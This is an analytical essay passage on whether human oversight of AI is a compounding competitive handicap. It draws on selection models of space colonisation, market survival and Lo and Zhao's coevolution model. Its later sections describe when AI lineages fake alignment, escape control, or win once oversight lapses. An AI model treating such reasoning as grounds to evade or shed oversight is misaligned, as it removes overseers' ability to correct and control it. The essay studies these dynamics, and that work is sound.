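The economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled such a slope mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, small ships called seeds fly to "oases", places with usable resources, such as stars. The first seed to land owns the oasis and grows a colony there, which launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, that colonists differ in what they want and are free to act on it, and that the process runs long enough for selection to work.

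If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the trip, then N/A seeds arrive on average. The speed of the frontier is the distance between one landing and the next divided by the time between them. If more than one seed per colony were arriving, some colony could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and pull ahead without its line dying out. Its descendants would become the new frontier, and others could overtake them in the same way, until no colony could give up more seeds for speed without dying out. Hanson shows that the frontier settles at the highest speed for which N/A is still at least one, so each colony founds one other on average.

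Colonists on a frontier like this have no resources to spare for a pleasant life. Suppose one lineage spends a tenth of its launching budget on making its colonists happy. Each colony then lands only 0.9 seeds on average, and because the loss compounds, the lineage has about half of one per cent of its original numbers after fifty generations. It could slow down to save resources, but then it would drop behind the frontier. Colonists on the frontier would also spend heavily on any improvement in survival. Suppose the risk per light year is constant and one ordinary seed in a million gets through. If hardier seeds halve that risk, one in a thousand gets through, and colonists should be willing to spend up to a thousand times as much on each.

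This connects the two problems that Carlsmith keeps apart. Hanson's settlers may start out as ordinary people in a wasteful race, when a treaty would suit them all. Later, the colonists at the frontier are those who value whatever it takes to stay there, and they no longer want a treaty. In March 1998, in an online exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson explained why a treaty would also be hard to enforce. The colonists are already moving at the fastest speed they can sustain, so the resources needed to catch a cheat who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with the size of the lead. Dai answered that other colonists in the same area would have to enforce it. Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If enforcement on the frontier is as hard as he thought, that era probably comes before the ships leave.

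The result depends heavily on the number of generations. Hanson's model has a great many short hops. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe fast, contrasts this with long-range settlement, which needs only a few generations and so gives internal competition less time to shape behaviour. The lineage that spends a tenth on happiness still has 73 per cent of its numbers after three generations, but would have almost none after fifty. Dai raised another doubt in the same exchange. If settlers are organised into large regions, only those at the borders need to race, and life in the interior might go on much as before. Hanson thought the interior would not stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to build a model to find out.

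Hanson's frontier is also less destructive than Carlsmith's locusts. He compares it to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Frontier colonists ignore any resource that takes too long to pay off, which may include most starlight and most of the mass of stars. A second, slower wave could live on what they leave. Hanson notes that a second wave from the same origin, travelling at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would have covered less than half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. By the same arithmetic, a humane civilisation that follows at 99 per cent of the speed would cover 97 per cent of the volume. It would never reach a fresh star first, but it might still get most of the starlight. However, Hanson did not analyse later waves in detail, and this hopeful reading assumes that the first settlers don't defend or spoil what they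 have no use for.

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler generalised Hanson's idea, arguing that some values lead to more expansion than others, so the civilisations that control the most territory should disproportionately have those values. He considers this trivially true but is unsure how much it matters. The main counterargument, which he raises himself, is that settling space is useful for almost any purpose, so civilisations with gentler values can grab territory first and use it as they like later. He cites Carl Shulman's argument that a civilisation devoted to happy lives would expand nearly as well as locusts.

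Buhler distinguishes selection between civilisations from selection among the agents within one, and thinks the second would be much stronger unless the civilisation fixes its values early. One reader thought both effects were weak, since selection needs many different agents competing for a long time, and the people now seeking control of advanced AI seemed only somewhat more grabby than average. Buhler replied that the pressure could grow if AI stays under human correction. In his example, an AI helps each human faction in proportion to its size. Some factions care only about expansion, while others insist on expanding safely. The cautious factions either lose the race or join the expansionists and get pushed out for slowing expansion.

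This exchange casts doubt on an advantage usually claimed for revisable goals. If people can change what their machines pursue, the factions that grow fastest can change it too. The civilisation might then never fall behind its rivals, but only because it had stopped being humane. Goals that people fix at the start are immune to this kind of selection.

Nick Bostrom's 2004 paper on the future of human evolution describes how competition might remove much of what humans value. In one scenario, uploaded minds (copies of human minds that run on computers) replace their own mental functions with standard modules because this is efficient, until a productive economy contains nobody who experiences anything. In another, the workers stay conscious but their lives are filled with drudgery, with no time for play, art or jokes. Carlsmith is less sure that competition would remove so much. Consciousness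 may come with any mind that can model itself and the world, in which case removing it would not make the mind more efficient. He finds it harder to believe that pleasure comes with any such mind, and he suspects that friendship which survives because it is useful would not extend to the weak. To the extent that such traits are useful, humane values are less of a handicap than they seem, because a locust would need some of the same traits.

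In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains Hanson's idea that we live in a "dreamtime", in which economic growth outpaces population growth and most people are well above subsistence. People can therefore act on many unprofitable values, such as by declining to have children or banning a useful technology, and still get by. Assadi thinks this may not last, because technology has to approach the limits of physics eventually, and digital minds are so easy to copy that their population could catch up with the economy. He treats both points as open to debate. If income did fall to subsistence, an expense that is trivial for a rich civilisation could determine whether people have descendants.

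### Prohibitions, dependants and second thoughts

Carlsmith lists several other ways the strategy-stealing assumption might fail. He does not say which would create a one-off disadvantage and which would create one that compounds, and several could do either.

Moral prohibitions are the most familiar handicap. They stop a decent agent from lying, cheating and stealing, which a paperclip maximiser would do. If two civilisations negotiate a border once and the honest one gets a tenth less territory because the other bluffed, the loss is one-off. A rule against copying minds without their consent is more serious if the economy grows by copying minds, because it lowers the growth rate itself. Neither rule is a disadvantage against a rival with a similar rule, and Carlsmith accepts that bad agents may have prohibitions of their own.

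Even people with no absolute prohibitions can be at a disadvantage if the most competitive strategy involves a great deal of suffering or tyranny, because they count that as a loss and their rival doesn't. Carlsmith warns against taking comfort from the success of liberal societies over the past hundred years. A century is a small sample, and it covers few of the possible political systems.

Buhler thinks his thesis supports the conclusion that the most powerful civilisations don't care much about suffering. A reader's comment under his essay describes one way this could happen. If the most advanced technology requires computer processes that suffer, civilisations that refuse to run them never develop it, and those willing to run them conquer the ones that refuse. The reader compares this technology to the summit of a mountain, which a civilisation that refuses the cruel step can reach only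 if some path avoids that step.

If there are several paths, the penalty is the gap in efficiency between the cruel method and the best humane one. If machines that don't suffer yield 5 per cent less new capital a year, a civilisation that could have grown at 2 per cent a year grows at 1.9 per cent, and the gap compounds. If the cruel method is the only path, the penalty falls on civilisations that refuse it absolutely. A civilisation that hates suffering but weighs it against other things might accept a limited amount to avoid being conquered by someone who would cause much more. It would keep up, but the moral harm would not appear in any measure of growth.

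Protecting vulnerable dependants, which Christiano also counted as a burden, is more likely to be a one-off drain on resources, because the people don't have to travel with the machines. The resources for protecting them are spent at home, and a frontier ship needs no more life support than a locust's does.

Preventing value drift takes resources in every generation, which agents that don't mind what their descendants care about can save. If checking adds 1 per cent to the resources needed for each new colony, a careful lineage that uses as much as its rival ends up 63 per cent smaller after a hundred generations. The true figure might be far lower, since copying a file exactly takes very few resources. Keeping goals stable in machines that go on learning is harder, and nobody knows how many resources that would take. The indifferent rival also gives something up, because its descendants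 may not want anything it wanted, even if they take over the universe.

Carlsmith's last candidate is an agent that doesn't stop to reflect. It adopts a strategy that causes a lot of suffering without asking whether it minds, though it would be appalled if it did ask. Reflection can be a one-off delay if a civilisation thinks hard once and then acts, but the delay is greater if every new situation needs fresh thought. A comment on the talk adds that a race to launch space probes might favour whoever skips reflection, and that this could be about as damaging as locusts. Haste should also cause more accidents, which would slow the agent down, but some of its mistakes are mistakes only by its own deeper values, and those don't slow it down.

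### Preventing locusts, or holding them off

If locusts are dangerous and nobody can bargain with them, the obvious remedy is to prevent them from arising or growing strong. Bostrom argued similarly in 2004 that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy to control evolution would work. Carlsmith's list of possible measures includes bans on creating agents with locust-like values, and limits on space settlement, reproduction, technical progress and military power. He finds the list frightening, and it reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

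Preventing selection might not even be possible, because it operates at many levels at once. A government that stopped it among spacefaring colonies could still find it operating inside its own ministries. Advocates of strong central control also tend to picture the ideal version, but Carlsmith points out that they may get a totalitarian one, or merely a stagnant and incompetent one that behaves like a guild keeping out newcomers. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of prevention, at least against locust-like values. When an audience member said this sounded like liberal democracy putting targeted limits on capitalism, he more or less agreed.

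Prevention has its own efficiency penalty. Inspecting every colony for locusts adds oversight overhead, and capping reproduction or technology lowers growth directly. Another questioner asked what would happen if a civilisation under such limits met aliens that had none. Carlsmith said it would lose to fully grown power-maximisers or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them. He guesses that life is so rare that there may be nobody else within reach.

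One questioner proposed tolerating every kind of value except the locusts'. Such a narrow ban would take fewer resources than general control. Carlsmith thought it would help if the other ways strategy stealing can fail proved harmless, but he wanted to go through those first.

The remaining reply is that locusts could do only limited damage even if they existed. A commenter on the transcript of the talk put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80 per cent, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would therefore lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. The reasoning is that places in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can defend a place with a small fraction of its resources, while an attacker would have to send far more to dislodge them. Carlsmith had already met many people who were confident that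 defence is easier, and seemed amused by their confidence.

The estimate amounts to a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything and a four-in-five chance of losing nearly nothing. Both outcomes are approximate. Easy defence protects only what a civilisation has already reached, so it would not save galaxies that the locusts get to first, and weak defences do not guarantee that locusts appear or win. The commenter also granted that serious precautions would be necessary if defence proved hard, and for as long as nobody was sure. According to another comment, the most efficient giant structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge, so a civilisation might have to build less efficiently to be safe.

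If defence is easy, a humane civilisation's losses largely end once all the territory has been claimed. It may have a smaller share, but it can keep that share even if it grows more slowly afterwards. If attack is easy, the contest never ends, and each compounding disadvantage continues to weaken it relative to its rivals.

Neither case covers a rival that destroys territory instead of taking it. The same commenter thought it about 40 per cent likely that a civilisation could trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. A locust with very few resources might then do as much harm as a large one, and a faster-growing economy would not protect its rivals.

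## Growth and evolutionary models of a small lasting cost

A disadvantage that compounds becomes decisive if competition lasts long enough, but "long enough" could be ten years or a million. The best-known warnings that competition will remove human overseers do not include a timescale.

### The claim that competition removes overseers

Hendrycks bases his warning on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA, so AI agents can meet them. Suppose people check only some companies' AI agents, the unchecked agents earn slightly more, and companies copy whatever earns more. Unchecked agents will then become more common, even if no company set out to abolish oversight. Hendrycks concludes that companies and countries that resist the trend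 will "simply be outcompeted".

Kulveit and colleagues also expect that people who resist will eventually lose their place to people who don't. They list several pressures to replace human workers. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions. These are good reasons to expect AI to replace human labour, but weaker reasons to expect unsupervised AI to replace supervised AI, since both are equally easy to copy.

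*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which a chief executive insists on human approval for major automated decisions. Her company takes hours over deals that competitors close in minutes. Several governments then require human oversight by law. Automated industries leave or stop trading with the regulated markets, and voters blame the politicians for the unemployment.

The scenario is plausible, but it contains no estimate of how much growth a company or country would lose, or for how long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The size of a compounding loss depends heavily on a similar assumption, that growth continues without interruption.

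### How a slower growth rate adds up

Suppose two civilisations start at the same size, and the rival multiplies its size by a total factor G before growth ends. If its growth rate is g and growth lasts for a time T, then G = e^(gT). Oversight cuts the other civilisation's growth rate by a fraction t, to (1 − t)g, so that civilisation multiplies its size by e^((1 − t)gT), which equals G^(1 − t). Dividing this by G gives the overseen civilisation's final size as a fraction of its rival's:

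G^(1 − t) / G = G^(−t)

The table compares a lasting cut in the growth rate with a one-off loss of the same percentage. It sets G to 10^13, roughly the Sun's total power output divided by the power humanity uses today. A civilisation that grew until it captured all the light of its star would grow by about this factor. The comparison is only an illustration, since nobody has measured t for a civilisation, and the losses researchers measure in present AI models are lower test scores, not slower growth.

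| Size of the loss (t) | Final size relative to the rival if oversight cuts the growth rate by t | Final size relative to the rival after a one-off loss of t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 74% | 99% |
| 5% | 22% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 90% |

In the formula, the loss depends on the total amount of growth, not on how long it takes. Growing by a factor of 10^13 takes about 1,500 years at 2 per cent a year and about 43 years at one doubling a year, but in both cases cutting the growth rate by a hundredth leaves the overseen civilisation at 74 per cent of its rival's size. The effect of a fixed delay, by contrast, depends on the speed of growth. A civilisation that starts ten years late is 18 per cent smaller than its rival if both grow at 2 per cent a year, and about a thousand times smaller if both double every year. Very fast growth therefore makes a long debate about goals much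 more dangerous, but does not change the harm from a proportional slowdown.

The loss is limited because growth eventually ends, which fixes G. If growth continued forever, any t above zero would eventually reduce the overseen civilisation's relative size to nothing. With G at 10^13, a t of 0.1 per cent never reduces that size by more than about 3 per cent. Beyond a single star, distance and the speed of light keep growth from staying exponential, so the formula shouldn't be applied to whole galaxies.

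Once the rival stops growing, the outcome depends on whether the two civilisations share a star. If each has its own, the overseen civilisation keeps growing until it reaches the same limit. At 2 per cent annual growth, it arrives about 15 years late if t is 1 per cent and about 170 years late if t is 10 per cent. If they share a star and divide it in proportion to their sizes when the rival reaches its limit, the overseen civilisation gets 43 per cent with t at 1 per cent and under 5 per cent with t at 10 per cent. Its share can still shrink after total growth ends if the two keep replacing each other's worn-out machines with their own, because the faster builder can continue to gain.

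The growth formula gives only a civilisation's relative size. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of the economy shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. Five per cent of a star's energy is still an enormous amount, so a civilisation at 5 per cent of its rival's size could support everyone on Earth in luxury, provided the rival respected its property.

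The value of t can be larger than the share of machines that supervise. Suppose a civilisation's machines build new ones equal to 6 per cent of the stock each year and 4 per cent wears out, so net growth is 2 per cent. If one machine in a hundred switches from building to supervising, new construction falls to 5.94 per cent and net growth to 1.94 per cent, a 3 per cent cut in the growth rate. By the time its rival has grown by a factor of 10^13, the civilisation is about 41 per cent of the rival's size.

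Oversight may also prevent disasters. If the unsupervised rival has a 26 per cent chance of destroying itself at some point while it grows, its expected final size equals that of an overseen civilisation with t at 1 per cent. With t at 10 per cent, the chance would have to be 95 per cent. Preventing disasters could fairly plausibly justify a 1 per cent cut in growth, but a 10 per cent cut is much harder to justify this way.

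### How long machines wait for people

The chief executive who takes hours over each deal loses time to decision latency. Let m be the machine time that a decision takes, D the wait for a human answer, and p the referral share, the fraction of decisions that machines must pass to a person before acting. A decision then takes m + pD on average, so the work takes (m + pD)/m times as long as it would without referrals. For example, if m is one minute and D is one hour, the work takes 61 times as long when machines refer every decision and 1.06 times as long when they refer one in a thousand.

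If a 6 per cent delay applies to everything a civilisation does to grow, it cuts the growth rate by 5.7 per cent. With G at 10^13, that leaves the civilisation at less than a fifth of its rival's size. To keep the delay, t, to 1 per cent, machines could refer only about one decision in 6,000 to humans.

Faster machines make the problem worse. If they become a thousand times as fast and people don't, m falls to 0.06 seconds, and referring one decision in a thousand again makes the work take 61 times as long. To hold the delay at 6 per cent, p has to fall in proportion to m, here to one in a million. Hendrycks suggests that computers could think a million times faster than people, on the grounds that microprocessors run at least that much faster than neurons. One second for a person would then be about 11 days for the machine, and an hour's wait would be more than a century. Holding the delay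 at 6 per cent would then require p to be one in a billion.

People can keep the delay small by approving larger pieces of work, without needing such a tiny referral share. If machines take a month to carry out a plan, waiting an hour for its approval adds only 0.14 per cent to the time. But machines a million times as fast would finish that plan in under three seconds, so the plans would have to grow until each covered what used to be thousands of years of work. By then, approving a plan would be hard to distinguish from setting a goal. If people set goals and can revise them while the machines keep working, p is zero for the work itself and the delay disappears.

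The formula overstates the delay when machines can do other work while they wait. A shipyard that needs approval for one hull can work on another. Only waits that hold up everything else, such as the wait for approval of the next generation of machines, slow growth by the full amount.

Human attention can also be too scarce even when delays don't matter. If a billion machines each make one decision a minute and refer one in a thousand to people, people receive a million questions a minute. If each question takes an hour of work, 60 million people must be working on them at any moment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which people's limited capacity to verify AI work becomes the binding constraint. Companies then gain by deploying AI that nobody has checked. The paper also identifies forces that counter this, including tools that help people check more and systems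 designed to fail safely when checks lapse.

Taking people out of individual decisions can help for reasons unrelated to speed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews evolutionary models of a game in which members of a group contribute to a common fund or risk losing everything. People can play for themselves and may make mistakes in each decision, or they can delegate to an agent and may make mistakes when programming it. In a simulation that allowed both, choosing an agent with a fixed strategy did best in the long run. The result favours setting a policy early and leaving it alone, at least in a game whose rules don't change.

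### Which investors survive in a market

Economists have studied a similar contest for decades. According to the market selection hypothesis, people who invest badly lose their money to those who invest well, until good investors hold nearly all the wealth. Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when this is true.

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) consider an economy with a limited total amount of goods, in which people can bet on every possible event. Each investor has beliefs about how likely the events are, and a discount factor, which measures how much they care about the next period compared with this one. In the simplest case, the discount factor is also the share of wealth that the investor saves each period. An investor's survival index is the logarithm of the discount factor minus a penalty for wrong beliefs. The penalty is the relative entropy of the true probabilities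 with respect to the believed ones, which is zero if the beliefs are exactly right. If an investor's index is below the highest in the market, their consumption shrinks towards zero, whatever their attitude to risk.

Suppose two investors, Alice and Bob, bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Alice knows it is fair, while Bob thinks it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If they save at the same rate, Bob's wealth falls relative to Alice's by about 2 per cent a round, and after a hundred rounds he typically has 13 per cent as much as she does. But if Alice saves 95 per cent of her wealth each round and Bob saves 98 per cent, his higher saving rate raises his wealth relative to hers by about 3 per cent a round, which more than offsets the 2 per cent he loses through his error. Alice's share of their combined wealth then shrinks towards zero, even though she is right about the coin.

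Overseers who live off investment income resemble Alice, and the same arithmetic applies to the earlier case of the frugal AI that catches up with people who spend most of what their fund earns. But supervision can also improve beliefs. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) uses a version of the index in which the penalty depends on the square of the forecast error, so halving an error removes about three quarters of the loss. If Bob paid an adviser 1 per cent of his savings every round to correct his estimate from 60 to 55 per cent, he would gain overall, because the correction is worth about 1.5 per cent a round. Human oversight that corrected comparable errors in the machines' beliefs could similarly raise the growth rate, though this becomes less likely as the machines become better informed than their overseers.

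A small disadvantage removes an investor only if it adds up without limit. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) prove in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* that an investor survives exactly when the total shortfall in growth against every competitor stays below some fixed amount. A one-off loss meets this condition, but a constant loss each round doesn't. Losses that shrink every round can still add up without limit, though the investor's decline may be very slow. For example, if the total shortfall is half the logarithm of the number of rounds, the investor has a hundredth of the competitor's wealth after 10,000 rounds. By then each round lowers that fraction by only 0.005 per cent, and it takes another 990,000 rounds to fall to a thousandth.

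The claim that oversight's penalty shrinks to almost nothing is therefore ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how fast the penalty shrinks. If the penalty shrinks fast enough, the damage is limited. If it shrinks slowly, it can still eliminate an overseer in the very long run, though the damage over any realistic period of growth might be modest.

Easley and colleagues also found that very small errors can ruin an otherwise excellent investor. A trader who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, beats slower and more cautious learners if the truth is among the possibilities the trader considers. If it isn't, or if the trader makes tiny mistakes in updating, the cautious learners win. They propose following the fast method while running the cautious one alongside it, and switching if the fast method falls too far behind. If the fast method was right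 all along, the expected shortfall stays constant however long the contest lasts. This comes close to a design for oversight that sacrifices little efficiency, since the slow, reliable check rarely interferes and the total loss is bounded. However, the check here is run by an algorithm that can measure performance directly in money.

The theory depends on its assumptions about the economy. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley show that the results can fail when people can't bet on every event, and *The Market Organism* mentions an over-optimistic trader who saves too much and comes to dominate such a market. Attitudes to risk also matter if the economy grows fast. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that the less risk-averse investor survives in a growing economy. By that result, a civilisation whose overseers make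 it more cautious would do badly. All of these models assume that contracts hold and nobody steals, so they leave out a rival that gains by breaking promises.

### Whether people do the breeding

An investor's wealth in a market grows or shrinks by fixed rules, but people decide which AI systems to copy, at least for now. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that this makes AI development more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, so a process can meet them and still be barely Darwinian. Engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas natural selection usually works through small variations that pass from parent to offspring. Breeders can also select for docility, and even ruthless competition among dog breeders produces gentle dogs if customers want them.

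This argument weakens Hendrycks's inference that competition will produce selfish machines, but it assumes that people keep choosing which machines to copy. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI could become very dangerous if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. They also leave open whether breeders who keep control would lose business to breeders who give it up.

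Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They want AI reproduction to stay under central human control. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, says this control has to be absolute and complete. Boudry has since published a commentary on their paper, and in *What Does AI Want?* he says they argue against the more optimistic view he developed with Friederich.

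People would have far fewer decisions to make if they controlled only the reproduction of AI rather than its every act. If a new generation of AI takes three months and its approval takes a week, each cycle is about 8 per cent longer. If all growth waited for new generations, the civilisation would have 12 per cent of its rival's size by the time the rival had grown by a factor of 10^13. But existing machines can keep building mines and power stations during the week, so the loss should be smaller. There is no loss if people can examine one generation while the machines are still preparing the next.

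Neighbours may also punish a rival that gives up control of its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state, so the others may threaten to sabotage its projects. An unsupervised civilisation could then lose more to sabotage than it saves on supervision. However, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same threat against a state that succeeds in controlling a very capable AI, because that state could also endanger its rivals. Such deterrence therefore discourages any large lead, whether or not the AI is supervised, and it requires rivals close enough to watch one another.

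### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model machines that depend on people at first but may later stop depending on them. The basic unit is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. Instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage, which might be a family of models from one company. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It takes three months to a year, so a human generation spans 25 to 120 of them.

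In each cycle an instance can put all its resources into making more instances, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or use a fraction c of those resources to do something useful for people, which they call aligned behaviour. Natural selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next and a single wipe-out cancels any number of good cycles.

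Making people better off gives an AI lineage an advantage only if people treat that lineage better than its competitors. If helpful AI makes people healthier and richer, they may spend more on AI of every kind, including lineages that did nothing for them. Those competitors then share the benefit without bearing the cost of helping.

That opportunity comes when something breaks. Instances of one lineage share software, data and hardware, so a single fault or power failure can disable them all. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. After a shared failure, instances need someone to repair and restart them, and people may prefer to restore those that have been useful. Alignment then works like insurance, because a lineage accepts a loss in ordinary cycles in order to survive the bad ones.

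If people judge perfectly and machines can't repair themselves, the best share of aligned behaviour is q/c, where q is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle and c is the efficiency penalty for behaving in an aligned way. With q at 2 per cent and c at 10 per cent, selection favours a lineage that is aligned a fifth of the time. A lineage that is never aligned dies out at the first shared failure, but constant alignment loses more efficiency than the protection is worth. This result depends on instances choosing independently. If they all act together, the lineage can't mix the two behaviours, so selection favours either full alignment or none.

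Two thresholds limit the effect. First, people must choose accurately which instances to restore, because a self-directed instance restored by mistake gets the protection without being aligned. With the same values of q and c, selection favours some alignment only if people choose correctly more than about 86 per cent of the time, even if the machines cannot restore themselves. Second, the machines must remain dependent on people. If h is the machines' own capacity for repair, as a fraction of what people provide, the best aligned share under perfect judgement is q/c − (1 − q)h. This share reaches zero when h is about 0.20, so selection favours no alignment in machines that can restore themselves a fifth as well as people can, however carefully people choose.

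Machines could gain this autonomy in several ways. A lineage can invest in its own backups and repair. Once a unit of resources spent on backups gives more protection than a unit spent on helping people, selection switches abruptly from full reliance on people to none. Even without better technology, a growing AI population has to share limited human help, so each instance gets less and h rises. People may also stop choosing carefully. Judging machines takes effort, and people who don't bother get most of the same benefits, so careful judges can die out unless they get enough of the benefit themselves.

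Rewarding machines in ordinary times works better than only rescuing them after failures. If people judge with 95 per cent accuracy, a reward worth about 11 per cent of an instance's normal output covers a 10 per cent cost of alignment, and selection then favours full alignment. Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of the model's parameters, with machines that couldn't repair themselves. Without rewards, selection favoured an aligned share high enough to sustain the human population in only 2.4 per cent of the combinations. With rewards worth 20 per cent of normal output, this rose to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao chose the parameter ranges as illustrations and warn against reading these figures as probabilities. The results still suggest that a civilisation that wants helpful machines should keep rewarding them for their help, and the rewards would themselves be a lasting cost.

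### Why alignment made by control can erode

People can also punish self-directed machines, for instance by refusing to deploy them. Lo and Zhao find that moderate punishment works better than severe punishment when judges make mistakes. In one example, alignment reduces output by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping control by 20 per cent, and judges are wrong a tenth of the time. Real compliance wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a machine's offspring. A smaller penalty makes open disobedience worthwhile, while a larger one harms wrongly punished honest machines so much that faking does better.

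Suppose the penalty is right and nearly all machines are aligned, and then control ends. If people no longer favour aligned machines in any way, each aligned lineage again shrinks by a fraction c relative to self-directed machines in every ordinary cycle, with no offsetting benefit. With c at 5 per cent and 50 cycles in a human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed machines falls in one generation to 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, of its former value. Self-directed machines still multiply faster, because the earlier alignment only changed which machines were common.

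Even with an 8 per cent figure, whether alignment collapses within a lifetime depends largely on how many self-directed machines remain when control ends. If they are only one in a million, they need between five and six human generations to become as numerous as aligned machines. If none remain and no new ones appear, alignment lasts. Selection is also slower when people still favour aligned machines. In simulations that began with a highly aligned population, the average aligned share stayed at or above 87 per cent during the first human generation and typically took 12 to 45 human generations to settle near its long-run level. People who checked the machines after 25 years might therefore conclude that alignment was safe when it was slowly disappearing.

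Growth is hard to sustain over such long spans. Lo and Zhao's simulated machines multiply by 1.5 in an ordinary cycle, so 74 cycles would increase their number by a factor of 10^13. At that rate they would run out of sunlight in less than two human generations. Selection could continue after that only if machines kept replacing one another, so a civilisation that secured its territory and stopped outsiders from replacing its machines might halt the erosion partway.

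### What "alignment" leaves out of oversight

Lo and Zhao define alignment by what a machine does for people, without considering whether people can direct, correct or stop it. Under their definition, a machine that runs hospitals counts as aligned even if nobody can switch it off. They would class a machine that uses all its resources to copy itself as self-directed, even if its owner ordered the copying and the machine would stop as soon as she asked.

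Christiano's proposal relies on machines of this obedient kind, which gather resources as fast as a rival's would and hand them over later. In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment would put them at no disadvantage while they were gathering, so selection would not work against them. The result that self-directed machines often win is therefore a much bigger problem for people who want services from machines all the time than for people who want to own the machines and decide later. Owners would still have to make sure that obedience survived copying, and the model has no variable for obedience.

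The model also leaves out decision latency. No instance waits for an answer, and judging machines reduces a person's reproductive success without slowing the machines. Lo and Zhao treat human behaviour as an inherited trait that natural selection changes over generations, though a parliament could change how people treat AI much faster. They regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

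The part of the paper closest to oversight concerns people who can manage without AI, who are less productive in ordinary times but can carry on when it fails. Lo and Zhao assume that society's ability to punish misbehaving machines is proportional to the number of these independent people. In one example, independence reduces human reproduction by 30 per cent, and at least 40 per cent of people must be independent to keep compliant machines ahead of self-directed ones. If AI fails once in 500 cycles, with 50 cycles to a human generation, selection favours independence in only about 32 per cent of people, too few to keep control. If it fails once in 100 cycles, far more people stay independent and humans keep control of the machines.

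More reliable machines can thus leave fewer people able to oversee them, even though nobody has decided to give up control. Lo and Zhao suggest institutions that preserve more human independence than individuals would maintain for their own benefit, much as an airline might require pilots to practise flying by hand. Spending on these institutions would be part of oversight overhead.

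## Physical estimates of the cost during expansion through space

Once a civilisation has captured all the light of its star, it can keep growing only by expanding to other stars. Its growth then depends mainly on distance and the speed of light, which are far better understood than the economics of a future society. This makes the efficiency penalty from oversight easier to estimate at this stage than during the earlier period of compounding growth.

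### How machines would settle other galaxies

Most proposals for settling distant galaxies rely on uncrewed von Neumann probes, machines that land on an asteroid or planet, mine it and build factories that make more probes. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out a design that uses only known physics. The part that lands and starts building weighs 30 grams, though they allow for up to 500 tonnes. Most of the remaining mass is fuel for braking. An antimatter-powered probe launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light would weigh 5 kilograms, and a fusion-powered one launched at 80 per cent would weigh 15 tonnes.

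Solar collectors around the Sun would power the launches. Machines would take Mercury apart to build the collectors, which would take about 31 years because each batch would power the mining for the next. Launching two fusion probes at each of the 762 million reachable galaxies would then take six hours of the Sun's entire output.

A humane civilisation could therefore reserve 99 per cent of its sunlight for its inhabitants and still complete the launches in 25 days, compared with six hours at full power. With 500-tonne machines, the launches would take 11,400 years at full power and over a million years at 1 per cent. The longer delay might matter if another civilisation had already set out.

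*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) is less optimistic about the hardware. It calls for probes of about 50 tonnes, mostly shielding, and for 100 to 1,000 of them per galaxy because so many would fail. Even so, a trillion launches would use only about 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output over a few thousand years. These energy figures exclude whatever it takes to keep the probes following their instructions from home for billions of years, which the essay lists as a requirement but sets aside as harder to analyse than the physics.

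### How much there is to reach

The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far any of these probes can get. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls everything within that distance the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. The distance a probe can reach is proportional to the speed it maintains, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so a probe that maintains 90 per cent of the speed of light can reach 73 per cent of the affectable universe, while one that maintains 10 per cent can reach only 0.1 per cent.

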